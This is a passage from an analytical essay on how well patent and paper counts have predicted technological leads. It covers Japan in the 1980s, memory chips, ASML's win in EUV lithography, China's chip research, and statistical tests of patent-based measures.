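Patent counts predicted Japan's lead most clearly in cars. Japan passed the United States in vehicle production in 1980, and Branstetter and Nakamura cite a detailed comparison of carmakers in which Japanese firms needed far fewer resources to develop a new model.

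Patent counts were badly wrong about robots and machine tools. Japanese factories used many more robots than American factories, several large American robot makers gave up production during the 1980s, and a foreign firm bought the last high-volume one in 1990. Japanese firms also came to dominate in machine tools for flexible manufacturing systems, which can switch between products. Yet American inventors had half of the US patents in both fields. Part of the reason must be that US patent counts favour home inventors, which raises the American share in every row. This bias also makes the three American matches less impressive, because always guessing "United States" would have got them right.

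The growth of Japan's share predicted technological leads no better. Japan's share grew fastest in computers, almost fourfold, but Japan didn't take the lead there. It grew slowest in robots, a field Japan led.

Citations were a somewhat better predictor. Papadakis lists four classes in which Japanese patents were cited most: cars, semiconductor electronics, photocopying and photography, and pharmaceuticals. This matched Japan's lead in cars, cameras and copiers. Canon, Nikon and other Japanese companies dominated the camera business, and Canon and Ricoh took much of the copier market that Xerox had created. Chips are a more complicated case, since Japan led in memory chips for a time.

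Japan's patents and papers falsely signalled a threat to the American lead in pharmaceuticals. Besides its highly cited patents, Japan had written a quarter of the world's pharmacy papers, its largest share in any subfield Papadakis lists. But GAO found that American drug companies had kept their global lead in both sales and new drugs.

Only some of Japan's leads lasted. Japanese camera makers kept theirs through the change from film to digital. By the mid-1980s, the United States imported far more consumer electronics than it produced, and Japan benefited most, but the South Korean company Samsung has been the largest maker of televisions since 2006. A count that compared only Japan and the United States could not have predicted Samsung's lead over Japanese companies such as Sony.

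Patents were also a poor measure of how widely Japan used its technology. Mowery and Teece report that Japanese manufacturers adopted robots and other advanced production equipment faster than American ones and used them more intensively. This was a lead in diffusion, which Ding thinks analysts neglect. An analyst would have found it by counting machines in factories.

### Extending the line

Narin and Frame's article is still a good description of the 1980s. Japan's share of patents did not mean that it already led in most technologies, and the article gave little support for that reading. It was also a mistake to assume that the trend would continue. Japan received 21 percent of US patents in 1989. Had its share risen by one percentage point a year, it would have reached 32 percent in 2000, but it was about 20 percent.

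Cantwell (1992), in *Japan's Industrial Competitiveness and the Technological Capabilities of the Leading Japanese Firms*, another chapter in the National Research Council volume, gives the most careful argument for expecting Japan's rapid progress to continue. It uses an index of specialisation called revealed technological advantage:

$$\text{RTA} = \frac{\text{country's share of patents in one field}}{\text{country's share of patents in all fields}}$$

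On the 1986 figures, Japan's score was 44/19, or about 2.3, in internal combustion engines and 9/19, or about 0.5, in jet engines. Cantwell calculated the index for 33 fields in the 1960s and compared it with the growth of all US patenting in each field up to the 1980s. Japan had specialised early in fields that later grew quickly, such as office machines, sound and image equipment, and photography. His argument then runs as follows:

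1. Countries change their specialisms slowly, because firms build on skills they already have.
2. Japan specialised in the fields with the most technological opportunity.
3. So Japan would keep up its high rate of technological change as long as the opportunities stayed in similar fields.

The figures for growth in each field's patenting included Japan's own patents, and Japan's patenting was growing much faster than any other country's. Fields in which Japan specialised would therefore have tended to grow faster even if they offered no special opportunities. The second premise could still be true, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

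Cantwell also defined the leader as the country with the fastest current rate of technological change, whatever level it had reached. By this definition, he could say that leadership had "switched from the United States to Japan" while the United States was still ahead in many products. Arguments about ASPI's tracker are similarly ambiguous about whether leading means having a high share or a rising one. Cantwell stated the condition on which his forecast depended, and that condition did not hold.

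### Slower research and the slump

Branstetter and Nakamura blame Japan's economic stagnation in the 1990s mainly on the collapse of share and property prices, the banking crisis that followed and the government's poor economic policies. They reject the idea that it proves Japan's technology had never been as good as its patents suggested.

They looked for technical weakness directly, in a panel of nearly 200 Japanese firms. In simplified form, their model is:

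$$\ln P_{it} = \beta \ln R_{it} + \gamma_t + \mu_i$$

Here *P* is the number of patents that firm *i* obtained from its applications in year *t*, and *R* is its research spending. The term *μ* accounts for each firm's patenting habits. The key term, *γ*, measures how many more patents firms in general got from the same spending in one year than in another. It rose sharply in the second half of the 1980s and grew little after about 1990. Weighting each patent by the citations it received within four years gave similar results. Electronics firms kept improving into the mid-1990s, while firms in other industries declined.

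This result relies on patents to measure research productivity, so it can't show independently that patents are a good measure. Firms might also have become choosier about what they patented in the United States, though citation weighting partly corrects for this. Interviews give the result some outside support. Japanese research managers told Branstetter and Nakamura that their large central laboratories had become bureaucratic and produced too few new products. They had done well at refining existing technology, but at the frontier they needed more engineers with doctorates, stronger universities and small firms to work with, all of which were easier to find in the United States.

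The economist Adam Posen took a more favourable view, arguing that Japan's innovative performance had changed little since the 1980s. He pointed out that many of the ten companies with the most US patents were still Japanese. Branstetter and Nakamura reply that these companies were not typical of their industries, but they agree with Posen that the slump had little to do with the efficiency of Japanese research. The slump may instead have done some damage to research, as struggling companies cut research budgets and moved researchers into other jobs.

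### The shift to software

The best explanation for the forecast's failure in computing and electronics is that the technology changed. In *Going Soft* (2013), Arora, Branstetter and Drev followed 133 American and 77 Japanese IT companies from 1983 to 2004. To see whether software was becoming more important to hardware, they measured how often hardware patents cited earlier software patents. After allowing for the growing number of software patents, they found that a patent granted in 1996 was 1.85 times as likely to cite software as one granted in 1990, and a patent granted in 2003 was almost 3.2 times as likely. Japanese patents cited software much less than others did.

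They also found that, for the same research spending, Japanese companies got about 70 percent more patents than American ones in 1983–1988 and 20 percent fewer in 2000–2004. Several things could explain the timing, including the slump, so the differences between industries are better evidence of the cause. Japanese companies started behind and caught up in electronics, which used the least software, but started ahead and fell behind in semiconductors and computer hardware, which used more. Stock market valuations of the companies' research followed a broadly similar pattern.

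This is compatible with Branstetter and Nakamura's finding that Japanese electronics firms kept improving. They defined electronics broadly and compared Japanese firms with those firms' own past performance, and a firm can improve every year while losing ground to a rival that improves faster.

Arora and colleagues tested several other explanations. A stronger yen should have hurt electronics most, since that industry sold more standard goods on price, yet electronics is where Japan's relative position improved. The results changed little when they left out American firms that went public during the venture capital boom, patents that drew on university inventions, or American companies that owned important technical standards. Arora and colleagues think a shortage of software engineers in Japan is a likelier cause, because American companies could hire from abroad much more easily. Japanese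 companies' research in the United States also involved more software than their research at home. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right.

In the Japanese personal computer market, software undid a strong position in hardware. NEC dominated the market in the 1980s with a machine that could handle written Japanese. In 1991 a group of companies led by IBM's Japanese subsidiary introduced DOS/V, an operating system that let ordinary IBM-compatible computers do the same without extra hardware, and NEC lost its dominance.

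American companies went on to lead in operating systems, databases and most other packaged software, and Cisco led in the routers that connect computer networks. Japan had successes too, notably in video games, and the mobile operator NTT DoCoMo put internet services on ordinary phones in 1999. But these did not give Japan the general lead in information technology that people had feared ten years earlier.

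In 1989, patents could have given only a faint warning that American companies would pull ahead through software. Patent counts largely missed American strength in software because companies mostly protected their programs with copyright and secrecy. Microsoft had only a handful of patents at the time. Japanese companies continued to get more hardware patents per company than American ones through the 1990s, so a simple total would have reassured Japanese observers. The gap in software patents began to widen in the late 1980s, but Arora and colleagues found it many years later by searching patent texts for words such as "software", when they already knew what to look for.

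## Semiconductors: memory chips, lithography and China's chip industry

Japan's national totals combined car engines with drugs and software, which may be why they were a good predictor for some products and not for others. Papers and patents from a single industry should be a better guide to that industry. Semiconductors make a good test because outsiders can find out what a chipmaker can build. Market researchers track each firm's sales, and every generation of chip has a first delivery date. Outsiders can also do a teardown, which means buying a phone, removing its chip and examining the layers under a microscope.

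A memory chip stores data. The most common type is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). One company's DRAM usually does the same job as another's, so makers compete on capacity, price and reliability. A processor carries out a program's instructions, and buyers have to consider which software it will run.

### Memory chips in Japan and Korea

Papers and patents both correctly indicated Japan's lead in memory chips in the 1980s. Papadakis found that Japan's semiconductor patents were among its most cited. Conference papers were an earlier sign. Chip engineers present their best new circuits each February at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, and in 1980 teams from NEC and the telephone company NTT each described a 256-kilobit DRAM there, when the standard chip on sale held 16 kilobits. Japanese companies began selling 256-kilobit chips three or four years later. They took 90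 percent or more of that market, according to Chuma and Aoshima's *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (2003).

Other evidence confirmed Japan's lead. Around 1980 Hewlett-Packard tested memory chips from three Japanese and three American suppliers, as Chris Miller recounts in *Chip War*. Fewer than 0.02 percent of the Japanese chips failed in their first thousand hours, compared with 0.09 percent of chips from the best American supplier. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM, gave up the business in 1985. The conference papers were a good guide because the people who wrote them also built the product, as with the Soviet papers on the tokamak.

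Patent counts clearly failed to predict the next change of leader. Samsung entered the DRAM business in 1983, several years behind the Japanese, with a 64-kilobit design licensed from the American company Micron. By 1992 it was the world's largest DRAM seller. In 1990, South Korean inventors had received 225 US patents of all kinds, compared with almost 20,000 for Japanese inventors. Korean patenting rose sharply later in the decade, when Samsung was already the leader.

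Samsung could win the memory chip market without many inventions because the customers had changed. Japanese companies had built memory for mainframes and telephone exchanges, whose owners wanted chips that would last for decades. Makers of personal computers replaced their models every year or two and wanted cheap chips, which Samsung learned to make in fewer steps. Samsung also kept building factories during slumps, when Japanese firms cut back. The American government unintentionally protected Samsung from these competitors, its strongest, through a 1986 trade agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese chips.

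American companies recovered through processors. NISTEP, the Japanese institute that also publishes paper counts, wrote in the early 2000s that memory had driven Japan's chip technology, and that the United States had regained the largest share of the world chip market through its skill in design. Intel owed its position to IBM's 1981 decision to put an Intel processor in its personal computer. Programmers then wrote so much software for Intel's design that a rival with a better chip had little to offer buyers. Arora and colleagues found the same shift towards software in their patent data.

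Well-informed people foresaw neither change. *Japan's Growing Technological Capability*, a State Department memo from September 1992, warned that the American edge in computers and software could erode (Egan 1992). Intel passed NEC that year to become the world's largest chip company.

### Patents as bargaining chips

In 1986 Texas Instruments sued eight Japanese memory makers and Samsung for infringing its patents, and later collected large royalties. *The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) explains how cases like this changed what a count of chip patents measures. It draws on data from 95 American semiconductor firms from 1979 to 1995 and on interviews with managers and lawyers at seven.

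In surveys in 1983 and 1994, research managers in the chip industry rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention, since a product could be obsolete before a court ruled on the patent. Yet the industry's patents per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending doubled from about 0.3 in 1982 to 0.6 in 1992. The figure hardly changed in manufacturing as a whole, and it fell in pharmaceuticals, where patents matter most.

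Their explanation starts with the cost of a state-of-the-art chip plant, which rose from about $100 million in the early 1980s to over $1 billion by the mid-1990s, while the plant's useful life halved to about five years. One chip can use hundreds or thousands of patentable ideas, many of which belong to other companies. In 1982 Congress created a new appeals court that favoured patent owners, and in 1986 Polaroid won almost $1 billion from Kodak and forced it out of instant cameras. A chipmaker now had to fear that a rival would shut its plant, and losing a week's production could cost millions. The best protection was to own enough patents to threaten the rival in return, so that both would agree to license their patents to each other.

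Patents are hard to value one by one, and several interviewees said that some negotiators counted them instead. This gave firms a reason to patent minor inventions they would otherwise have ignored. One manufacturer raised its yearly applications from around 100 in 1993 to over 650 in 1996 while its research budget stayed fairly stable. Its staff were "harvesting" ideas already in the laboratory, so the increase did not require them to invent more.

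A rival explanation was that research had become more productive. The economists Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner favoured it for American industry as a whole, partly because the new court didn't seem to make foreigners any keener on US patents. Hall and Ziedonis tested the idea for chips with a model of this form:

$$E[p_{it}] = \exp(X_{it}\beta + \gamma_t)$$

The left side is the expected number of successful patent applications from firm *i* in year *t*, *X* includes the firm's research spending and size, and *γ* measures how readily firms in general patented that year. *γ* rose even with spending and the mix of firms held constant. Firms with heavy investment in factories accounted for most of the rise, which fits the fear of a shutdown much better than it fits a general improvement in research. The improvements the managers described were mostly in how they handled patents.

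Branstetter and Nakamura's study of Japanese firms has a yearly term of the same kind, which rose in the late 1980s. They took the rise as a sign of better research. Harvesting could also explain part of the rise, but their citation-weighted results make it unlikely to explain all of it.

Some chip companies have other reasons to patent besides bargaining. Companies that design chips and pay others to make them have no factory that a court could shut down, and those Hall and Ziedonis interviewed mostly wanted patents to keep competitors out and reassure investors. The sample also leaves out IBM, Motorola, Toshiba and Samsung, because diversified companies don't report their chip research separately. Those companies owned many of the patents involved in chip negotiations worldwide, so the study may understate how much bargaining has inflated national patent counts.

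### Lithography and the wrong favourites

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, much as an enlarger prints a photograph. The finest line it can print depends on three quantities:

$$\text{resolution} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts, and *k*₁ reflects everything else about the process. *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry* (Chuma, 2005) lists a 2004 machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, an NA of 0.93 and a resolution of 65 nanometres, which makes *k*₁ about 0.31. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With the same *k*₁ and the NA of 0.33 used in the first production machines, the resolution drops to about 13 nanometres.

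That improvement took more than 30 years. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use nearly flawless mirrors instead of lenses. Lasers make the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second.

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, has managed to sell such a machine. It was an unlikely winner. The American firm GCA had about 90 percent of the market for the previous type of machine in 1980, and Nikon and Canon of Japan took it away during the following decade. Chuma and Aoshima give these later shares of the world market, in percent:

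| Year | Nikon | Canon | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 45 | 29 | 14 |
| 1998 | 44 | 23 | 23 |
| 2000 | 36 | 21 | 30 |
| 2002, first half | 31 | 20 | 45 |

The last figure includes SVG Lithography, an American rival that ASML had bought. ASML now has roughly 90 percent of the market for all lithography machines.

Nikon had a stronger patent position than ASML. Chuma searched US lithography patents granted from 1984 to 2003 and judged that Nikon still had the better component technology, although ASML and its partners Zeiss and Philips had been adding patents quickly since the mid-1990s. Nikon's patents were also valuable. In 2001 it sued ASML over seven that covered features of ASML's newest machines, and in 2004 ASML and Zeiss paid $145 million to settle. The trend in patent counts would have been a better guide to ASML's rise than their level, but it gave no advance notice because ASML's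 sales were already rising by the mid-1990s.

The companies kept using patents as Hall and Ziedonis describe. *ASML, Zeiss and Canon Cross-license Lithography Equipment Patent* (2007) reports an agreement that let each side sell products using the other's technology. Nikon sued ASML and Zeiss again in 2017, after their truce had expired. ASML (2017) complained that it had tried for years to get a cross-licence that reflected "the increased strength of our patent portfolio". ASML and Zeiss paid Nikon €150 million to settle in 2019. By then Nikon had been out of the EUV race for eight years and ASML had won it, but Nikon was earning money from its patents used in ASML's machines.

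Counting researchers would have given a different wrong answer, the United States. In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, VerWey (2024) uses a list of about 300 people who made important contributions to EUV up to the mid-1990s. About 225 worked in the United States, 45 in Japan and 30 in Europe. In the early 2000s, NISTEP treated EUV as an American strategy for taking the lead in lithography as well as in processors, which was a sensible reading of the research. But in 2001 ASML had bought SVG, the last American company that could have built an EUV machine.

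### How ASML got there

Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT in Japan produced the first EUV images, using a new kind of layered mirror to focus them. When he reported the result in 1986, his audience was "highly skeptical", according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by SPIE, the optical engineering society. In ASML's own history, *Making EUV*, Hofman (2022) traces the mirrors to Russian research in the 1970s. American government laboratories took up EUV in 1988. When their funding ended in the mid-1990s, Intel formed a consortium with other chipmakers and committed $250 million to keep the researchers together.

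The American government would not let the consortium license its work to Nikon or Canon, because taxpayers had paid for some of it and the government feared Japanese competition. It let ASML join in 1999, after Intel urged it to and ASML promised to build a factory in the United States and buy 55 percent of components there. This political decision, which no database of papers or patents would have shown, probably did as much as any invention to determine who would lead.

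Nikon and Canon designed and made their own lenses and most other important parts, while ASML bought lenses from Zeiss and got Philips to develop the stage, the fast-moving table that holds the wafer. An EUV machine has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML reportedly makes only about 15 percent of it. VerWey lists American and German suppliers for the light source, and Japanese suppliers for the light-sensitive chemicals and the blanks for the masks that carry the circuit pattern. ASML's main achievement was to make all this work together for years at a time, fast enough for chipmakers to earn a profit.

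Chuma and Aoshima disagree with the many people in the industry who thought that buying from outsiders beat making everything in-house. ASML was so close to Zeiss and Philips, through exclusive contracts, shared staff and seats on its board, that the three resembled one company. Until the mid-1990s Nikon and Canon had better lenses than Zeiss. Then improved measuring instruments let all three lens makers find and correct tiny errors, and the Japanese advantage virtually disappeared. Patents accumulated over 15 years would still have reflected that advantage.

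Chuma's own explanation is that ASML divided its machine into modules early in development, so that outsiders could understand the design and help fix it. He supports this with data on who co-wrote conference papers. From the mid-1990s ASML and its partners wrote more and more papers with chipmakers, chemical suppliers and makers of other equipment. Nikon's engineers, and to a lesser extent Canon's, mostly published alone. A project that began in 1999 at IMEC, a Belgian research centre, had seven researchers from ASML and 35 from other organisations, including Intel and Texas Instruments, all learning to use ASML's prototype.

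This is one of the few signs in the open literature that distinguished the eventual winner of the EUV race from the losers before the race was over, and a national count omits it. Fractional counting would also have reduced the Netherlands' credit for each joint paper. But Chuma was explaining a lead that ASML already had in ordinary lithography, and he noted that Japanese chipmakers had long kept their processes secret from equipment makers, so Nikon may have had fewer potential co-authors. His statistics also link Nikon's market share to the fortunes of Japan's chip industry, and Nikon lost customers when the country's memory makers lost ground to Samsung.

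The number of EUV papers was also a poor guide to timing. VerWey counts 1,035 publications in the standard reference book on the technology, with peaks around 1993 and 2006 and a steep fall after each. The second fall might have seemed to support a conference speaker's 2005 prediction that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. Canon gave up on EUV by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML, short of money, sold shares to Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2012. The first phones and other devices with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. The light source was the last and hardest problem, but it produced comparatively few papers, perhaps because the companies working on it kept their methods secret.

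VerWey still thinks that analysts can use publications to spot emerging technologies, and suggests thresholds such as 100 contributors and 50 papers a year for five years. EUV had only about 15 papers a year from 1989 to 1993, the period in which he sees its first signs of coherence, which is well below that threshold. The thresholds also come from a technology that succeeded. In 1997 an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to ordinary lithography, behind methods based on X-rays, electrons and ions. Those methods also had active researchers and substantial corporate funding, so the same thresholds might have flagged all four. Analysts would need to test the thresholds on the three that failed.

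### Chinese papers and patents

China appeared to be far ahead in chip research in early 2025. *The state of global chip research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, found about 475,000 papers on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023. Chinese organisations had authors on 34 percent of them and American ones on 15 percent. Among the most-cited 10 percent, the shares were 50 and 22 percent. ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot* also ranks China first in AI hardware research.

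A later version of ETO's data, covering 2019 to 2024, is very different from the earlier one. The table's paper totals and citation averages for the earlier period come from Asia Times.

| | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers | 160,852 | 20,786 |
| American papers | 71,688 | 12,187 |
| China's share of the most-cited tenth | 50% | 18% |
| US share of the most-cited tenth | 22% | 18% |
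| Citations per Chinese paper | 14.8 | 2.5 |
| Citations per American paper | 17.6 | 3.9 |

The periods share five of their six years, so chip research can't have changed this much. ETO probably narrowed its definition of the field. Its first list of highly cited papers featured graphene and other two-dimensional materials, which many physicists and chemists study but commercial chip factories hardly use. If the new definition excludes much of that work, China's huge lead was probably largely in materials science, and ETO has the two countries about level at the top in research closer to actual chips.

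The later version also ranks companies. Samsung comes first with 275 papers. State Grid, China's electricity utility, has 98, and ASML has 66. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, isn't in the top ten.

In its *Documentation*, ETO tells readers not to use its counts alone to decide who is ahead. ETO's lead analyst, Zachary Arnold, was a little bolder when the first figures came out, saying that they are arguably "showing us where things are headed" (Ngo 2025, *China outpaces US in next-gen chip research dominance*).

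Patent totals, like ETO's first figures, put China ahead. Mathys & Squire, a London firm of patent attorneys, counted about 81,000 semiconductor patent applications worldwide in the year to March 2024, of which about 47,000 came from China and 21,000 from the United States. Chinese local governments had for years paid inventors to file, a practice Beijing has been trying to end. Chinese chipmakers also have the same reasons as American ones to build up patents for use in negotiations. Most of the Chinese patents apply only in China. They could help a Chinese company bargain with a foreign one that sells there, but they are little evidence of whether the Chinese company can match the foreign one's products.

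### What Chinese factories could make

In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without saying who had made its processor. The Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. (The number is now a label for a generation of chips and no longer the size of any part.) Many American officials were surprised, because the Netherlands had never let China buy an EUV machine.

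Huawei's own phones give an unusually clean measure of the lag. In October 2018 it had launched the Mate 20 with a 7-nanometre processor from TSMC, so SMIC was almost five years behind. The CIA used the same method for Soviet computers, and its warning about quantity also applies. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with older machines. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each step leaves 99.5 percent of chips undamaged. Then 96 percent survive nine steps but only 84 percent survive 34:

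$$0.995^{9} \approx 0.96 \qquad 0.995^{34} \approx 0.84$$

Each extra step also takes time on an expensive machine. SMIC had matched a product from 2018, but at a higher cost and probably in smaller numbers.

There were good public warnings before the phone appeared, but they did not come from paper or patent totals. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so everyone in the industry knew that older machines could make them. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, wrote that the company had finished developing its 7-nanometre technology and could start trial production the following April. In July 2022 TechInsights found a simple 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine.

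In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, which people close to the project thought optimistic.

Here the open literature did contain a clue. Lin Nan, a former head of light-source research at ASML, moved to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai. In March 2025 Lin's group published a paper in a Chinese laser journal on a new way to generate EUV light, and Reuters found that the group had filed eight patents on light sources in 18 months. Eight patents would not stand out in a yearly total of 47,000, so an analyst had to know to look for Lin's name, just as Flyorov knew which names to look for in 1942.

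SMIC has kept improving its process without EUV. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a newer Huawei processor and found that its design was denser than the 2023 chip's but still fell short of the 5-nanometre chips TSMC had been selling since 2020. By then TSMC was starting production at 2 nanometres. *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, a Wikipedia article, lists ASML as the only company selling EUV machines as of 2025, and Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* still called ASML the chokepoint for leading-edge chips in April 2026. At the end of 2026, China's target date for making chips with EUV is more than a year away.

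China is behind in some kinds of chip but competitive in flash memory, which keeps data without power. In late 2022 TechInsights found that the Chinese company YMTC had brought a flash chip with more than 200 layers to market before Samsung. YMTC makes the memory and its control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds them together. According to South Korean press reports in 2025, Samsung agreed to pay for a licence to YMTC's bonding patents. A licence fee from the market leader is much better evidence of a valuable invention than thousands of domestic filings, although Nikon's case shows that an inventor can collect such a fee and still lose the market.

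China also has the largest share of value added in world chip manufacturing, according to the National Science Board, so its papers and patents match its lead in production. They also suggest a lead in processor performance, which China so far does not have. That lead may still come, but the other episodes show no consistent delay that could be used to predict when. Japanese papers on memory chips preceded products by about four years. EUV research took more than thirty years to produce a commercial machine, and the company that sold it came from none of the countries with the most researchers or patents.

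| Episode | What the counts indicated | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Japanese strength in papers and cited patents; almost no Korean patents | Japan led in the 1980s, then Samsung from 1992 | Three or four years from Japan's papers to its products; Korea's patents rose after its lead |
| Lithography | Nikon ahead in patents, the United States in EUV researchers | ASML became the only seller of EUV machines | 33 years from the first EUV images to the first devices on sale; neither favourite won |
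| China's chips | China far ahead in patents, and ahead or level in highly cited papers | Processors about five years behind in 2023; an early lead in one type of flash memory | Still open for processors; official target of 2028 for chips made with Chinese EUV machines |

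## Statistical tests of patents and citations as measures of technical progress

Some chip patents covered trivial ideas, others were useful mainly in negotiations, and some important work was never patented. Economists have tested the usual statistical corrections for these problems by comparing patents with independent records of invention, such as prize lists or histories of how fast batteries improved. Most of these studies compare industries or technologies, and only a few provide evidence about countries.

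### Inventions without patents

Measuring how much patent counts miss requires a list of inventions compiled without regard to patents. The 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London provides one, because local committees chose exhibits for novelty and usefulness. *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser 2007) checked all 6,377 British and 550 American exhibits for patents. The British catalogue noted which exhibits had patents, and Moser matched the American exhibitors with US patent records by name. Only 11 percent of the British exhibits and 15 percent of the American ones had patents.

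The share of exhibits with patents depended mostly on the industry. Among British exhibits in 1851, it ranged from 5 percent in chemicals to 30 percent in manufacturing machinery. Isaac Singer worked out how a rival's sewing machine worked in 11 days, so a machine builder without a patent had little protection. Dye makers could rely on secrecy because nobody in 1851 could work out a dye's recipe from a piece of coloured cloth. Secrecy became riskier as chemical analysis improved, especially after the periodic table appeared in 1869. None of the American chemical exhibits of 1851 had a patent, but 16 percent did in 1893 and 18 percent in 1915. Some of the growth in chemical patents therefore reflected competitors' better analysis rather than more invention.

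Looking only at the best inventions makes this problem worse. British exhibits that won prizes were somewhat more likely to have patents, at 16 percent, but the gap between industries widened. Among the prize-winners, 47 percent of manufacturing machines had patents, compared with about 5 percent of exhibits in mining and metallurgy.

The obvious correction is to divide each industry's patents by the share of its inventions that get patents:

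$$\text{estimated inventions} = \frac{\text{patents}}{\text{share patented}}$$

Suppose country A has 300 machinery patents and country B has 100 chemical patents. Dividing these counts by the British patenting rates of 1851 gives A about 1,000 inventions and B about 2,000, so B leads. But this correction needs a rate for each industry, country and period, and it is impossible for American chemicals in 1851 because the rate was zero.

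National patent laws can also bias patent counts. Moser's earlier paper, *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, found that inventors in countries without patent laws concentrated on fields where secrecy protected inventions well, such as food processing and scientific instruments. A patent count would therefore have missed much of what those countries did best.

Modern inventors seem to leave many products unpatented too. Since 1963 an American magazine, now called *Research and Development*, has given annual awards to about 100 new products that a jury considers technically significant. In *Reassessing patent propensity*, Fontana, Nuvolari and colleagues (2013) looked for US patents on the 2,802 winners from 1977 to 2004. They counted a product as patented if a patent covered even one of its components. By this measure, just under 10 percent of all winners were patented, as were about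 13 percent of those that came from companies alone.

The differences between countries matter more for judging technological leads. Only 8 percent of award winners with an American applicant had patents, against 25 percent of Asian winners, most of which were Japanese. American winners outnumbered Asian ones by about 13 to one (2,397 to 187), but by only about four to one among winners with patents. The magazine that gives the awards is American and may well favour American products, but that wouldn't explain why the ratio changes so much. The difference in patenting also remained after Fontana and colleagues controlled for field and type of organisation. The patents were US patents, which normally overstate American strength, yet they still made Japan look about three times as strong relative to the United States as the awards did.

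The 10 percent figure is probably too low. Fontana and colleagues searched only for patents granted within three years before or after the award, and they could not always identify the right patent from the magazine's descriptions. They list other estimates, including those from company surveys by Edwin Mansfield, by Wesley Cohen and colleagues, and by Anthony Arundel and Isabelle Kabla, and from Ross Thomson's study of a New York exhibition.

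| Study | What it covered | Share patented |
|---|---|---|
| Moser | British exhibits, 1851 | 11% |
| Thomson | Exhibitors in New York, 1853 | 60% |
| Mansfield | Patentable inventions of large US firms, 1981–83 | 77% |
| Cohen and colleagues | New products of large US firms, 1991–93 | 49% |
| Arundel and Kabla | New products of large European firms, 1993 | 36% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Award-winning products, 1977–2004 | 10% |

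The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. Mansfield left out unpatentable inventions, and Thomson counted exhibitors instead of exhibits. Even so, an analyst using these estimates to adjust a patent count for unpatented inventions could justify multiplying it by anything from 1.3 to 10.

### Weighting patents by their citations

Weighting is a more successful correction for patents of unequal value. Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, tested it on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into an image of a slice of the body. Hospitals could choose among models that differed in price, speed and sharpness. From their choices, Trajtenberg estimated how much the improvements in each year's new models were worth. He then compared those gains with 456 American patents on the technology. His weighted count gives each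 patent one point, plus one for every later patent that cites it:

$$\text{weighted count} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 + C_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of patents and *C* is the number of citations each one receives. Three patents with 0, 1 and 20 citations have a total score of 24, while ten patents with one citation each have a total score of 20.

The weighted count closely followed the value of the improvements, while the simple count instead followed the companies' research spending. In this technology, the sceptics were right that patent totals measure effort rather than value, and weighting by citations largely solved that problem.

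Citation counts would not have shown which country would lead in CT scanners. The British company EMI introduced the first scanner in the early 1970s, and the patent behind it became one of the most cited in the field. General Electric of the United States overtook EMI within a few years, and EMI had left the business by about 1980.

Investors and award juries also seem to value inventions whose patents are highly cited. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, studied more than 4,800 American manufacturers and found that patent counts weighted by citations matched the firms' stock market values better than unweighted counts. Most of the improvement came from firms that owned very highly cited patents. Fontana and colleagues found that patents on award-winning products had a median of seven citations, compared with four for other patents of the same year and class.

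The main drawback of citation counts is that they take time to build up. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Lafond, 2018) found that patents collect citations much more slowly than papers do, which makes important patents harder to spot early. Adjusting for a patent's age helps, but doesn't remove the delay. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) instead compares the wording of patents, and rates a patent as significant if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Historians can use this method for periods with poor citation records, but an official judging last year's patents still has few later ones to compare them with.

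### Which technologies improve fastest

Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several colleagues compared patents with the performance of machines and materials. They collected long records such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram, or the number of transistors on a chip. Most technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year:

$$q(t) = q_0\, e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

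Here *q* is performance at time *t*, *q*₀ is performance at the starting time *t*₀, and *k* is the improvement rate. Memory chips had a *k* of 0.43, so their performance doubled about every 19 months. Batteries had a *k* of 0.07, so their performance took almost ten years to double.

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared *k* with ten patent measures across 28 technologies. The table gives seven of the correlations. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

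| Patent measure | Correlation with improvement rate |
|---|---|
| Average citations within three years | 0.76 |
| Average publication date of the earlier patents cited | 0.72 |
| Average year of publication | 0.54 |
| Average citations to date | 0.48 |
| Share of patents with more than 20 citations | 0.38 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 |
| Share of references that go to scientific papers and other non-patent sources | 0.20 |

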